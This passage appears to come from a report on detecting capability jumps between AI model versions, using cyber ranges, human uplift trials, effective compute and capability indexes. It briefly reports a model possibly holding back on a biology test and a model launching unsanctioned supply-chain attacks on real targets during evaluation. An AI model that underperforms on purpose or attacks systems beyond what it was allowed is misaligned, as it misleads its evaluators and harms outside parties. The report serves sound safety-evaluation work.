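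AISI gave Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit on its short tasks. It tested several earlier models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, mostly with 10 million tokens and gave them only five attempts at the 100 million limit. The oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, never had more than 10 million. Measuring the jump from those two to Mythos Preview therefore means comparing all three at 10 million tokens or retesting the older two with the higher limit.

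In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, though AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved state) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that a notable jump does not always require a new release. A company that tests an early checkpoint and sells a later one could therefore miss a jump within a single model.

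### Why steps and completions disagree

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were 6 steps apart on average, which is 19% of the steps in the range. Mythos Preview finished the range in 30% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 never did, so their completion rates were 30 percentage points apart. A company with a 10-point rule would have reviewed Mythos Preview on either measure, but one with a 25-point rule would have reviewed it only if it counted completions.

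The average also obscures the difference between finished and unfinished attempts. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three attempts it finished. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement came from the three finished attempts.

Completions can rise quickly because an attack of this kind succeeds only if every necessary step does. Anterola and colleagues likewise calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its phases. A model with a 96% chance of completing each of the 32 steps will finish the whole attack in 27% of attempts and complete between 17 and 18 steps on average. At 98% per step, it will finish in 52% of attempts and average about 23 steps. The two extra percentage points per step nearly double the completions but raise the average number of steps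 by only a third.

Real steps vary in difficulty, so a model can also improve a lot without raising its completion rate. A model that moves from 5 steps to 15 has improved a lot, but if a difficult step 16 stops it every time, its completion rate is still zero. Similarly, in the early result on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial equipment, so AISI could say little about its ability to attack that equipment.

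Both measures are useful for a trigger. The average number of steps shows progress earlier, before any model can finish. Completions are closer to what a victim would care about, but they are a crude measure with so few attempts. With ten attempts, one extra success raises the completion rate by 10 percentage points, which is enough by itself to trigger the hypothetical company's rule.

### Bigger budgets and better software

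A model's score on a range also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with a higher limit. The 22-step average therefore applies to this model only at that limit, and an attacker who spent more could get further with the same model.

Recent models make better use of large token budgets, so the size of the jump depends on the budget. Two models may score about the same at 10 million tokens but far apart at 100 million, because the older one stalls in between. A company should compare them at several budgets, including the largest that a serious attacker would plausibly pay for.

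The software around a model also affects how well it hacks. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap *harness*, the software that passes a model its tools and instructions, then closed the gap. An attacker could have made the same improvement without waiting for a new model.

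*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that most audits of frontier models overlook this kind of improvement. Hackers usually know whether an attack has worked and often stand to make money from it, so they have the feedback and the motive to keep refining their software. To keep elicitation equal, a company therefore has to test the reference model again whenever it improves the harness. If it never updates the harness, the comparison is fair but both scores may be too low.

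### Zero Energy and the late-2026 models

After April, AISI built harder ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate systems of user accounts for the company's corporate, management and research parts. The network's defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated computer for administrators. Unlike the designers of The Last Ones, Zero Energy's builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

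The models began on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but they had no account in any of the company's systems. AISI told them only to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research systems. To do this, they had to form hypotheses about the defences, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

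In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The gap between Sol and Astra was therefore 100 points on Zero Energy, but it could be at most 6 points on Irregular's short network attack tasks, where Sol had scored 94%.

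The models saturated the range on its first use. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If GPT-6 Astra is the reference model, GPT-6.2 Astra's measured gain on Zero Energy is zero, because both models finished every time.

The newer model was nevertheless much faster and cheaper. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A trigger based on the cost or time of a successful attack would have registered this gain even after the completion rate had reached its maximum. The lower cost also matters in itself, because a criminal with a fixed budget could attempt more than twice as many attacks. But cost and time don't measure skill alone, because a company can also reduce them by cutting its prices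 or buying faster chips.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. From Mythos Preview's results, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks after somebody had gained access to them. AISI also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models, and Zero Energy was part of its response.

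Zero Energy added automated protection but still had no security staff, human or AI, to notice and respond to the attack. Zorz lists several other limitations. AISI had to turn off a built-in Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no leftovers from older systems, and it did not use the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. The tests also ran with the models' safeguards disabled, so they measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

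AISI had also made an error in the router's settings that let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. The models could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to require.

These limitations affect a jump trigger less than an estimate of real-world danger, because a flawed test can still show which of two models is more capable. If Sol faced the same faulty router as Astra, it had the same shortcut and still failed. Anterola and colleagues similarly call The Last Ones the best available public proxy for the ability to carry out a multi-step attack without help, though not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

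The comparison is misleading when the range leaves out a skill that improved much more or much less than the skills it tests. Zero Energy, for example, didn't test stealth, because no security team was watching the network. In Irregular's short tasks, Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, so the 100-point gap between them might have been much smaller if a competent team had been watching.

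*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), concludes that tests now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. This dependence is a further problem for a jump trigger. If the defenders perform worse than usual against the new model, or have learned from facing the old one, the difference in scores partly reflects the defenders. Automated defenders would be easier to keep the same, although a model could learn their patterns of behaviour.

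Models can also be tested on real systems. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and they found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise tested models as defenders, in a system messier than simulated networks. But AISI fixed the problems it found, so it cannot give the next model exactly the same test.

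A single range also covers only one kind of network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers a set of open ranges that any researcher can use, which makes it easier for outsiders to check a company's claim that a new model is no better than the last. But solutions to open ranges can leak, just as solutions to CTF tasks can. The project reported in June 2026 that AI systems could not yet carry out whole attacks reliably. Six months later, both Astra models were reliable on Zero Energy.

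Models have also attacked real outside targets when testers asked them only to complete a cyber evaluation, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) recounts. Anyone who runs such tests therefore needs secure containment.

### Screening with tasks and confirming with ranges

CTF suites work best as a screen that a company runs on every version. Their main advantage is that the company can run the short tasks in parallel, score them automatically, and learn which skills have improved. It can also skip the tiers that its models have already mastered. The suites do not necessarily use less computing, since five attempts at each of AISI's 95 tasks, at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 1.2 billion tokens, slightly more than ten full attempts at The Last Ones would use.

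The screen should have three possible results. If the new model clearly gains on tasks that the reference model often failed, it should go on to a range. Little or no gain on tasks with plenty of room for improvement is a reason to rely on the earlier review, provided the company gave both models the same tools and budget. If the reference model had already solved nearly everything, the suite cannot be used to measure a jump, and treating the result as "no jump" would have been a serious error with GPT-6 Astra. In that case, the company should use a range whatever the new score.

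Running an existing range is cheap for a frontier developer. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy come to about $2,000. Designing and securing a range that the latest models have not already solved costs more. Zero Energy lasted for one round of tests, so companies and institutes need to have the next range ready before the current one saturates.

Success on a range is strong evidence of a jump. If the reference model failed every attempt and the new one finishes most of them under the same conditions, that counts as a jump, and the company should start the full review. Failure is weaker evidence that there was no jump, because the model may have lacked a better harness or a larger budget, or gotten stuck on a step that has little to do with the danger. Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April, and a later checkpoint of the same model finished it three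 times.

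## Measuring a jump with uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much a model helps a person, whereas a cyber range measures what the model can do by itself. Uplift matters most for dangers that still depend on people's manual work and judgement, such as biological weapons. Uplift studies come closer to measuring the real danger than benchmarks do, but comparing two versions this way takes so many participants that companies can't do it for every release.

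### Uplift over no AI and uplift over the last version

To measure a jump, researchers recruit people with suitable skills and randomly assign them to one of three groups, which work without AI, with the reference model or with the new model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than another, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. Everyone gets the same task, time and other resources. Graders score the work without knowing who had which model, because a grader who expects the new model to help might mark its users more generously.

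Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI, 20% with the reference model and 25% with the new one. The new model's uplift over no AI is 15 percentage points, and its users succeed 2.5 times as often as the control group. Its uplift over the reference model is only 5 points, and its users succeed 1.25 times as often as the reference model's users. A jump trigger should be based on the 5-point figure. The 15-point figure helps a company judge how dangerous the new model is, but 10 of those points come from abilities the reference model already had.

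The main published trials measure uplift over no AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. The interviews suggest that comparing versions directly is often infeasible because each new model requires new participants. One researcher said of these trials, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just rerun."

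One advantage of comparing two versions is that participants don't have to know which one they are using, as long as the company gives both groups the same chat window. In a study that compares AI with no AI, participants always know whether they have it, and their expectations of it can affect how they work.

### Anthropic's trials, version by version

RAND ran an early biological planning exercise, published in 2024, in which some people playing attackers wrote plans with a language model and a control group used only the internet. Anterola and colleagues report that the exercise found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

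Anthropic has come closest to tracking uplift across versions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed it as the only AI company out of seven with a human uplift trial as of July 2025. That trial had groups of 8 to 10 people.

In a later series, PhD-level experts wrote a detailed virology protocol, either with Claude or with only the internet. Graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures, up to a maximum of 18. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that either of two results would be an important signal of increasing capability: an average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

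| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Uplift over internet-only control | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not given | 0.403 | 1.32x | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 1.82x | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 1.97x | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | Not given | 6.6 |

Opus 4.5 fell just short of the 2x signal. Its users' average score was 34% higher than that of Opus 4's users, but the ratio of its users' score to the control group's was only 8% higher. This is because participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had twice as much time, which helped the control group too. Dividing each score by its ratio gives control scores of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic therefore compared each model with its own control group. This removes the effect of the extra time only if it raises scores by the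 same proportion with and without AI.

The 2x signal is an absolute threshold because it compares working with the model to working without AI, not to working with an earlier model. A rise from 1.97x to 2.01x would reach it, while a much larger jump from 1.1x to 1.9x would not.

Opus 4.6 then scored lower than Opus 4.5. The size of the fall is uncertain, because Anthropic originally reported Opus 4.5's score as 0.668 but gave it as 0.61 in the Opus 4.6 system card. Participants using Opus 4.6 also had one day less. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on automated tests, passing the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set, while Opus 4.5 had passed three.

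Anthropic also compared the two versions in a second trial, in which molecular biologists with PhDs proposed novel research workflows. The groups with AI scored about twice as high as the control groups, but the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the models were equally helpful, because the trial for Opus 4.6 had only 20 participants. With ten people in each of two groups, a study can reliably detect only very large differences, of at least about 1.3 *standard deviations* (a measure of how widely scores vary).

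Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic published the protocol results without confidence intervals, and warn that both the rise towards 2x and the later fall may be noise. If each group had ten people and the standard deviation of their scores was a third of the group's average, the 95% confidence interval around 1.97x would run from about 1.5x to 2.6x, which includes both Opus 4's result and the 2x signal. Another possible explanation for the fall is that Opus 4.6 recognised the test and held back.

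Anthropic also changed the signal. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the limit on critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8 and did not mention the 2x ratio. Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later, and its users averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's test results. That would have met the old signal but was far from meeting the new one. Anthropic had lowered the limit before this result, after consulting experts, on the grounds that 1.8 better represented the obstacles people face when they carry out a protocol. The new limit would not have affected a jump trigger based on the change in failures, since 4.3 was still an improvement on every earlier model.

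Some of Anthropic's later trials were very small. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. A study with groups of that size can reliably detect a difference only if it is larger than two standard deviations. In a biological trial of the same model, all five teams of three used it.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. The median rating in biology was 2, and the biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. Such ratings compare versions directly and at little cost, but they depend on a few people's opinions. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

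### Larger trials in the laboratory and in hacking

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use AI models along with the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five practical tasks. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before grading so that graders could not tell which group a sample came from.

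Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI slightly hindered people or that it more than doubled their success.

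Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. A company looking for a jump would learn more from progress on these steps than from a final outcome that almost nobody reaches.

AI helped much more in a trial of computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success with AI to the odds without it. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4. Anyone who sets a trigger at "2x" has to specify which ratio they mean.

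AISI commissioned RAND to run a hacking trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the results were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds.

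RAND's participants used several models, including OpenAI's o3 and its successor GPT-5. If the researchers had divided the AI users evenly among the five models they name, each model would have had about 16 users, far too few to measure a jump from one model to the next.

Newer models soon surpassed these results. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour with little human guidance, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had up to eight hours. Once a model can do the whole task alone, researchers can measure the next jump with automated tests instead of recruiting participants. This doesn't work for biology, where laboratory work still needs people.

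### How many participants a comparison needs

Two groups can differ by chance even if their models are equally helpful. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of mistaking such a chance difference for a real one. They also aim for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they are looking for. If *p* is the success rate with the reference model and *q* the rate with the new one, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

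7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

The number 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% standards. The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small difference requires very large groups.

Distinguishing a 10% success rate from 20% requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 people per group. This would be enough to measure the reference model's uplift over no AI in the earlier example. Distinguishing the reference model's 20% from the new model's 25% requires 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 people per group.

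The studies that Paskov and colleagues examined had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. If a study has 55 people in each group and 20% succeed with the reference model, about 44% would have to succeed with the new model for the study to reliably detect the gain.

Even a carefully planned trial may be too small. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, so they calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough. Far fewer people succeeded in both groups. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A company that assumes there was no jump whenever it finds no significant difference would often miss a real one.

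A study that scores participants on a continuous scale needs fewer people than one that records only pass or fail. It needs about 63 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but about 390 per group to detect a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between successive model versions may well be that small.

Studying every version is therefore impractical. Each participant in the laboratory trial could spend up to 156 hours on it, so the same trial with 2,200 people could take up to about 340,000 hours. A company that released a model every six weeks would need around 19,000 participants a year to study every version.

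A company could instead wait until several updates have accumulated, then run a trial comparing the latest model with the last one it studied. If three updates have each added 5 percentage points, the trial compares 20% with 35% and needs only about 135 people per group. The company would have to use cheaper tests to cover the versions in between and to decide when a trial is due. Uplift studies are too slow and expensive to be the trigger, so they would be part of the review that a trigger starts.

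### Delay, leaks and practice

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that the ethics review, experiments and interpretation for an uplift study could take weeks to months. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the practical work alone took eight weeks, longer than the gap between some model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1 during those weeks, and the researchers gave both to the AI group, so their results describe the help available over one summer rather than the help from any particular model.

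Outside researchers may not notice that a model has changed. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw the same model begin to refuse more requests after an update, and no longer had access to the earlier version. In RAND's hacking trial, the AI refused requests from half of its users. If a new model refuses more often than the old one, its measured uplift may fall even though its underlying ability has risen, so the company should test low-refusal copies of both models.

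Control groups can hardly avoid AI now that search engines and other everyday tools include it. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use. Excluding those 4 people did not change the conclusions. In a comparison of two versions, the jump can likewise look smaller if people assigned to the reference model secretly use a stronger one, because this brings the two groups' results closer together.

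Participants are also getting better at using AI. If a company tests one model in January and the next in July, the July group may do better partly because its members had six more months of practice. Testing both models at the same time avoids this. The company must also decide how skilled its participants should be, because people may learn to get more out of a model long after its release. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but some people in the AI group barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis.

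All of these trials use substitutes for the real task and the real attacker. A written protocol is quick to grade, but Anthropic acknowledges that writing one may correlate poorly with carrying it out. The large gains on computer-based tasks and the small or absent gains in the laboratory support this caution, though the two trials used different tasks. A study also has to choose one route to the harm, and finding no jump on that route does not rule out a jump on another. A substitute task can still show which model helps more, as a flawed cyber range can, but a written test may show little gain for a model that improves mainly at practical guidance.

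### Sharing a control group

A company that tests three versions at once can compare all of them with one control group, so it needs four groups instead of six. Reusing an old control group saves more, but the comparison is fair only if the task, time limit, graders and kind of participant have stayed the same. Anthropic's control group had two days in the Opus 4 study and four in the Opus 4.5 study, so the earlier group could not have been reused. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest standardizing tasks and control conditions, which would make reuse easier.

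Comparing the uplift from two separate trials is the most expensive method. Chance affects the results of four groups instead of two, so the trials need more people. Suppose 10% of each control group succeeds, compared with 20% of people using the older model and 25% of people using the newer one. Detecting the difference between the models this way takes about 6,600 people in total. A single trial that compares the two models directly takes about 2,200 and needs no control group. The company should still include a control group from time to time to track the total uplift over no AI.

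One of the researchers also pointed out that companies often release products in stages. If chance or logistics determines who gets a new version first, researchers can compare those users with people still on the old one. For ordinary work such as programming, this could supply thousands of participants at little cost. The method would be much harder to use for weapons-related tasks, because a company can't ask its customers to attempt them.

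### Estimating uplift one step at a time

Anterola and colleagues propose asking experts to estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack, with and without AI. Multiplying the estimates for each stage gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, as with the steps of a cyber range. For a jump trigger, the experts would estimate the chances with the reference model and with the new one. In a *Delphi* panel, experts give their estimates separately, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

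Suppose an attack has four stages and the panel estimates an attacker's chances of completing them with the reference model at 80%, 50%, 20% and 25%. The chance of completing all four is 2%. If the new model raises the first stage from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises to only 2.25%. If it instead raises the third from 20% to 40%, the overall chance doubles to 4%. Anterola and colleagues would therefore count uplift mainly at the stages that hold attackers back. They would also allow for alternative routes, because an attacker with two independent routes through a stage, each with a 20% chance, has a 36% chance that at least one works.

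Experts can give ranges instead of single figures. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values, producing a spread of possible uplift ratios. Anterola and colleagues sketch a rule under which a model would trigger a review if at least a tenth of the simulated ratios exceeded a set level, such as 2x. Uncertainty would make a review more likely under this rule, whereas in a small trial it makes a jump harder to detect.

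The estimates may still be wrong, particularly in biology, where there are almost no sophisticated modern attacks to check them against. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would succeed without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. A panel that made the same mistake would have triggered a 2x rule even though the models had no detectable effect on completion.

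Small experiments on single stages could correct such errors. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. In the four-stage example, a model that raises the success rate of the second stage from 50% to 70% also raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 2% to 2.8%. A study would need about 5,700 people per group to detect that gain in the whole attack, but about 90 per group to detect it in the second stage alone, provided the researchers complete the first stage for the participants.

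## Expressing the jump as one number: effective compute, capability indexes and rates of progress

A company that tests a new model with hacking tasks, cyber ranges and uplift studies measures gains in points, completions, hours and ratios. To apply one limit to all of them, it needs a common unit. The three in use are multiples of training compute, points on an index built from many benchmarks, and the length of task a model can complete. A company can also calculate a rate of progress by dividing the gain by the time it took.

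### Why ten points on one test are not ten points on another

Suppose one benchmark has 100 tasks of almost equal difficulty, and another has 100 tasks that range from trivial to nearly impossible. A modest improvement in skill can raise a model's score on the first from 20 to 80, because most of the tasks come within reach together. The same improvement might add only 10 points on the second, where just the next few tasks come within reach. Averaging the two scores doesn't help much, because changes in the average come mostly from whichever benchmark is more sensitive at the models' current level.

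*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the quality-adjusted price of AI services, gives two further reasons not to rely on a single benchmark. No benchmark has a score for every model, and benchmarks saturate and drop out of use. A company that measured its 2024 models on one test and its 2026 models on another can't subtract one score from the other.

### Effective compute: reading a score back through a scaling curve

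The calculation of effective compute starts with a *scaling curve*. A company trains several models by the same method but with different amounts of computing, tests them, and plots their scores against compute. Suppose the invented company does this with the method it used for model A, and finds that each doubling of compute adds 6 points to the hacking score. A scored 40, so twice A's compute would have produced a score of 46, and four times A's compute would have produced 52. Version C scored 52. Its gain in effective compute is therefore 4x, however the company achieved it. In general:

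multiple of compute = 2^(points gained ÷ points per doubling)

Version B, which gained 7 points, works out to about 2.2x. C did not necessarily use four times as much compute as A. If it used 1.5 times as much, better methods account for the remaining factor of about 2.7. Anterola and colleagues quote a similar example from Anthropic's policy, in which a 3x increase in compute and a 3x improvement in algorithmic efficiency combine to give a 9x "effective scaleup".

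The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If a doubling of compute added 4 points instead of 6, C's 12-point gain would be equivalent to 8x the compute rather than 4x.

Scaling curves are smoothest for *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it after pretraining and before any post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

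But loss does not register anything a model learns in post-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, lists the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

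From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed but the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to *reinforcement learning*, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers. A trigger that converted loss into effective compute would have let o3 through and stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

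A company could instead draw the curve using the benchmark scores of finished models, as in the example with A and C. This counts gains from post-training, but the multiple then depends on the benchmark. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 30 points on a mathematics test and 1 point on a test of factual knowledge, and each doubling of compute used to add 6 points on both. The model's effective compute has grown 32x as measured by the mathematics test and 1.1x as measured by the factual test. The 32x may also lie far beyond the largest model on the curve, in which case nobody knows whether that much compute would have produced that score. The 4x and 6x rules in early safety policies date from a time when most gains came from pretraining, and effective compute has become a less meaningful unit as pretraining's share of the gains has fallen.

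### Capability indexes and the model behind the ECI

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known capability index, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It relies on *item response theory*, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index that it built on the same scale as the ECI. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

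1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*, the slope, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The ECI fits the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope.

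Under the formula, equal gains in score can require different gains in ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 40% to 50% takes 0.41 units of ability, and going from 85% to 95% takes 1.21 units, about three times as much. With a slope of 2, each of those gains takes half as much ability.

The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, so a computer adjusts them together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The models do not all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as the sets of benchmarks overlap. If an old model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2 and a new model has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them. Epoch AI can therefore add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate, and the index keeps working as long as the best models still score below the maximum on some of its benchmarks.

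*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, describes how Epoch AI builds the index. Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero, and it takes each model's best result across the available settings, such as different levels of thinking effort. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

Those two anchors are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5 scores 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that does not make it "15% more capable", and a jump trigger should not be defined as a 10% rise in the index. Using each model's best results can also affect a trigger, because a new model that testers have run at five settings has more chances of a high score than an old one they ran at two.

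Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from a different set of benchmarks. AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, and outsiders can't recalculate them without the underlying results.

### Time horizons and months of progress

Unlike a capability index, a time horizon has a natural unit. METR introduced the measure for general software tasks in 2025 and usually uses a success rate of 50%, while AISI uses 80%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method as tying an ability score to something people can interpret, hours of human work. The ECI has no such link, so it can combine many benchmarks that lack human completion times.

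Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a company can convert a jump into months of ordinary progress:

months of progress = doubling time × log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

Suppose the reference model has a horizon of 4 hours and the new one 12 hours, a threefold increase, or about 1.6 doublings. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the jump equals 11 months of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which would reduce that to less than six months. A rule that requires a review after "six months' worth of progress" would therefore require one if the company used the original trend, but not if it used the recent one.

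Like AISI's suite before it, METR's was running out of hard tasks. Anterola and colleagues judged it close to saturation by May 2026 and preferred the ECI for their proposed rate trigger.

Index points also convert into months. On Anthropic's index, Claude models gained about 16 points a year between March 2024 and February 2025. At that rate, a 10-point jump equals about seven months of progress, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months.

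### The rate trigger in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*

Anterola and colleagues propose that a company should count as having crossed a threshold when its models improve at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They calculate the rate from two of the company's frontier models, where a frontier model is one that scored higher than everything the company had released before it:

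rate = (new score − old score) ÷ (new release date − old release date)

The company divides this by a fixed baseline slope, *r*₀. The trigger trips if the result is 5 or more and the two models are at least three months apart. If the previous frontier model is less than three months older, the company uses an earlier one for the comparison. Otherwise, a company that released a new model every two months could never trip the trigger.

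Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview with scores that they read off a chart in Anthropic's system card:

| Comparison | Points gained | Days | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) | 16 | 357 | 16.36 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (145) to Mythos Preview (161) | 16 | 134 | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (152) to Mythos Preview (161) | 9 | 61 | 53.85 | 3.29 |

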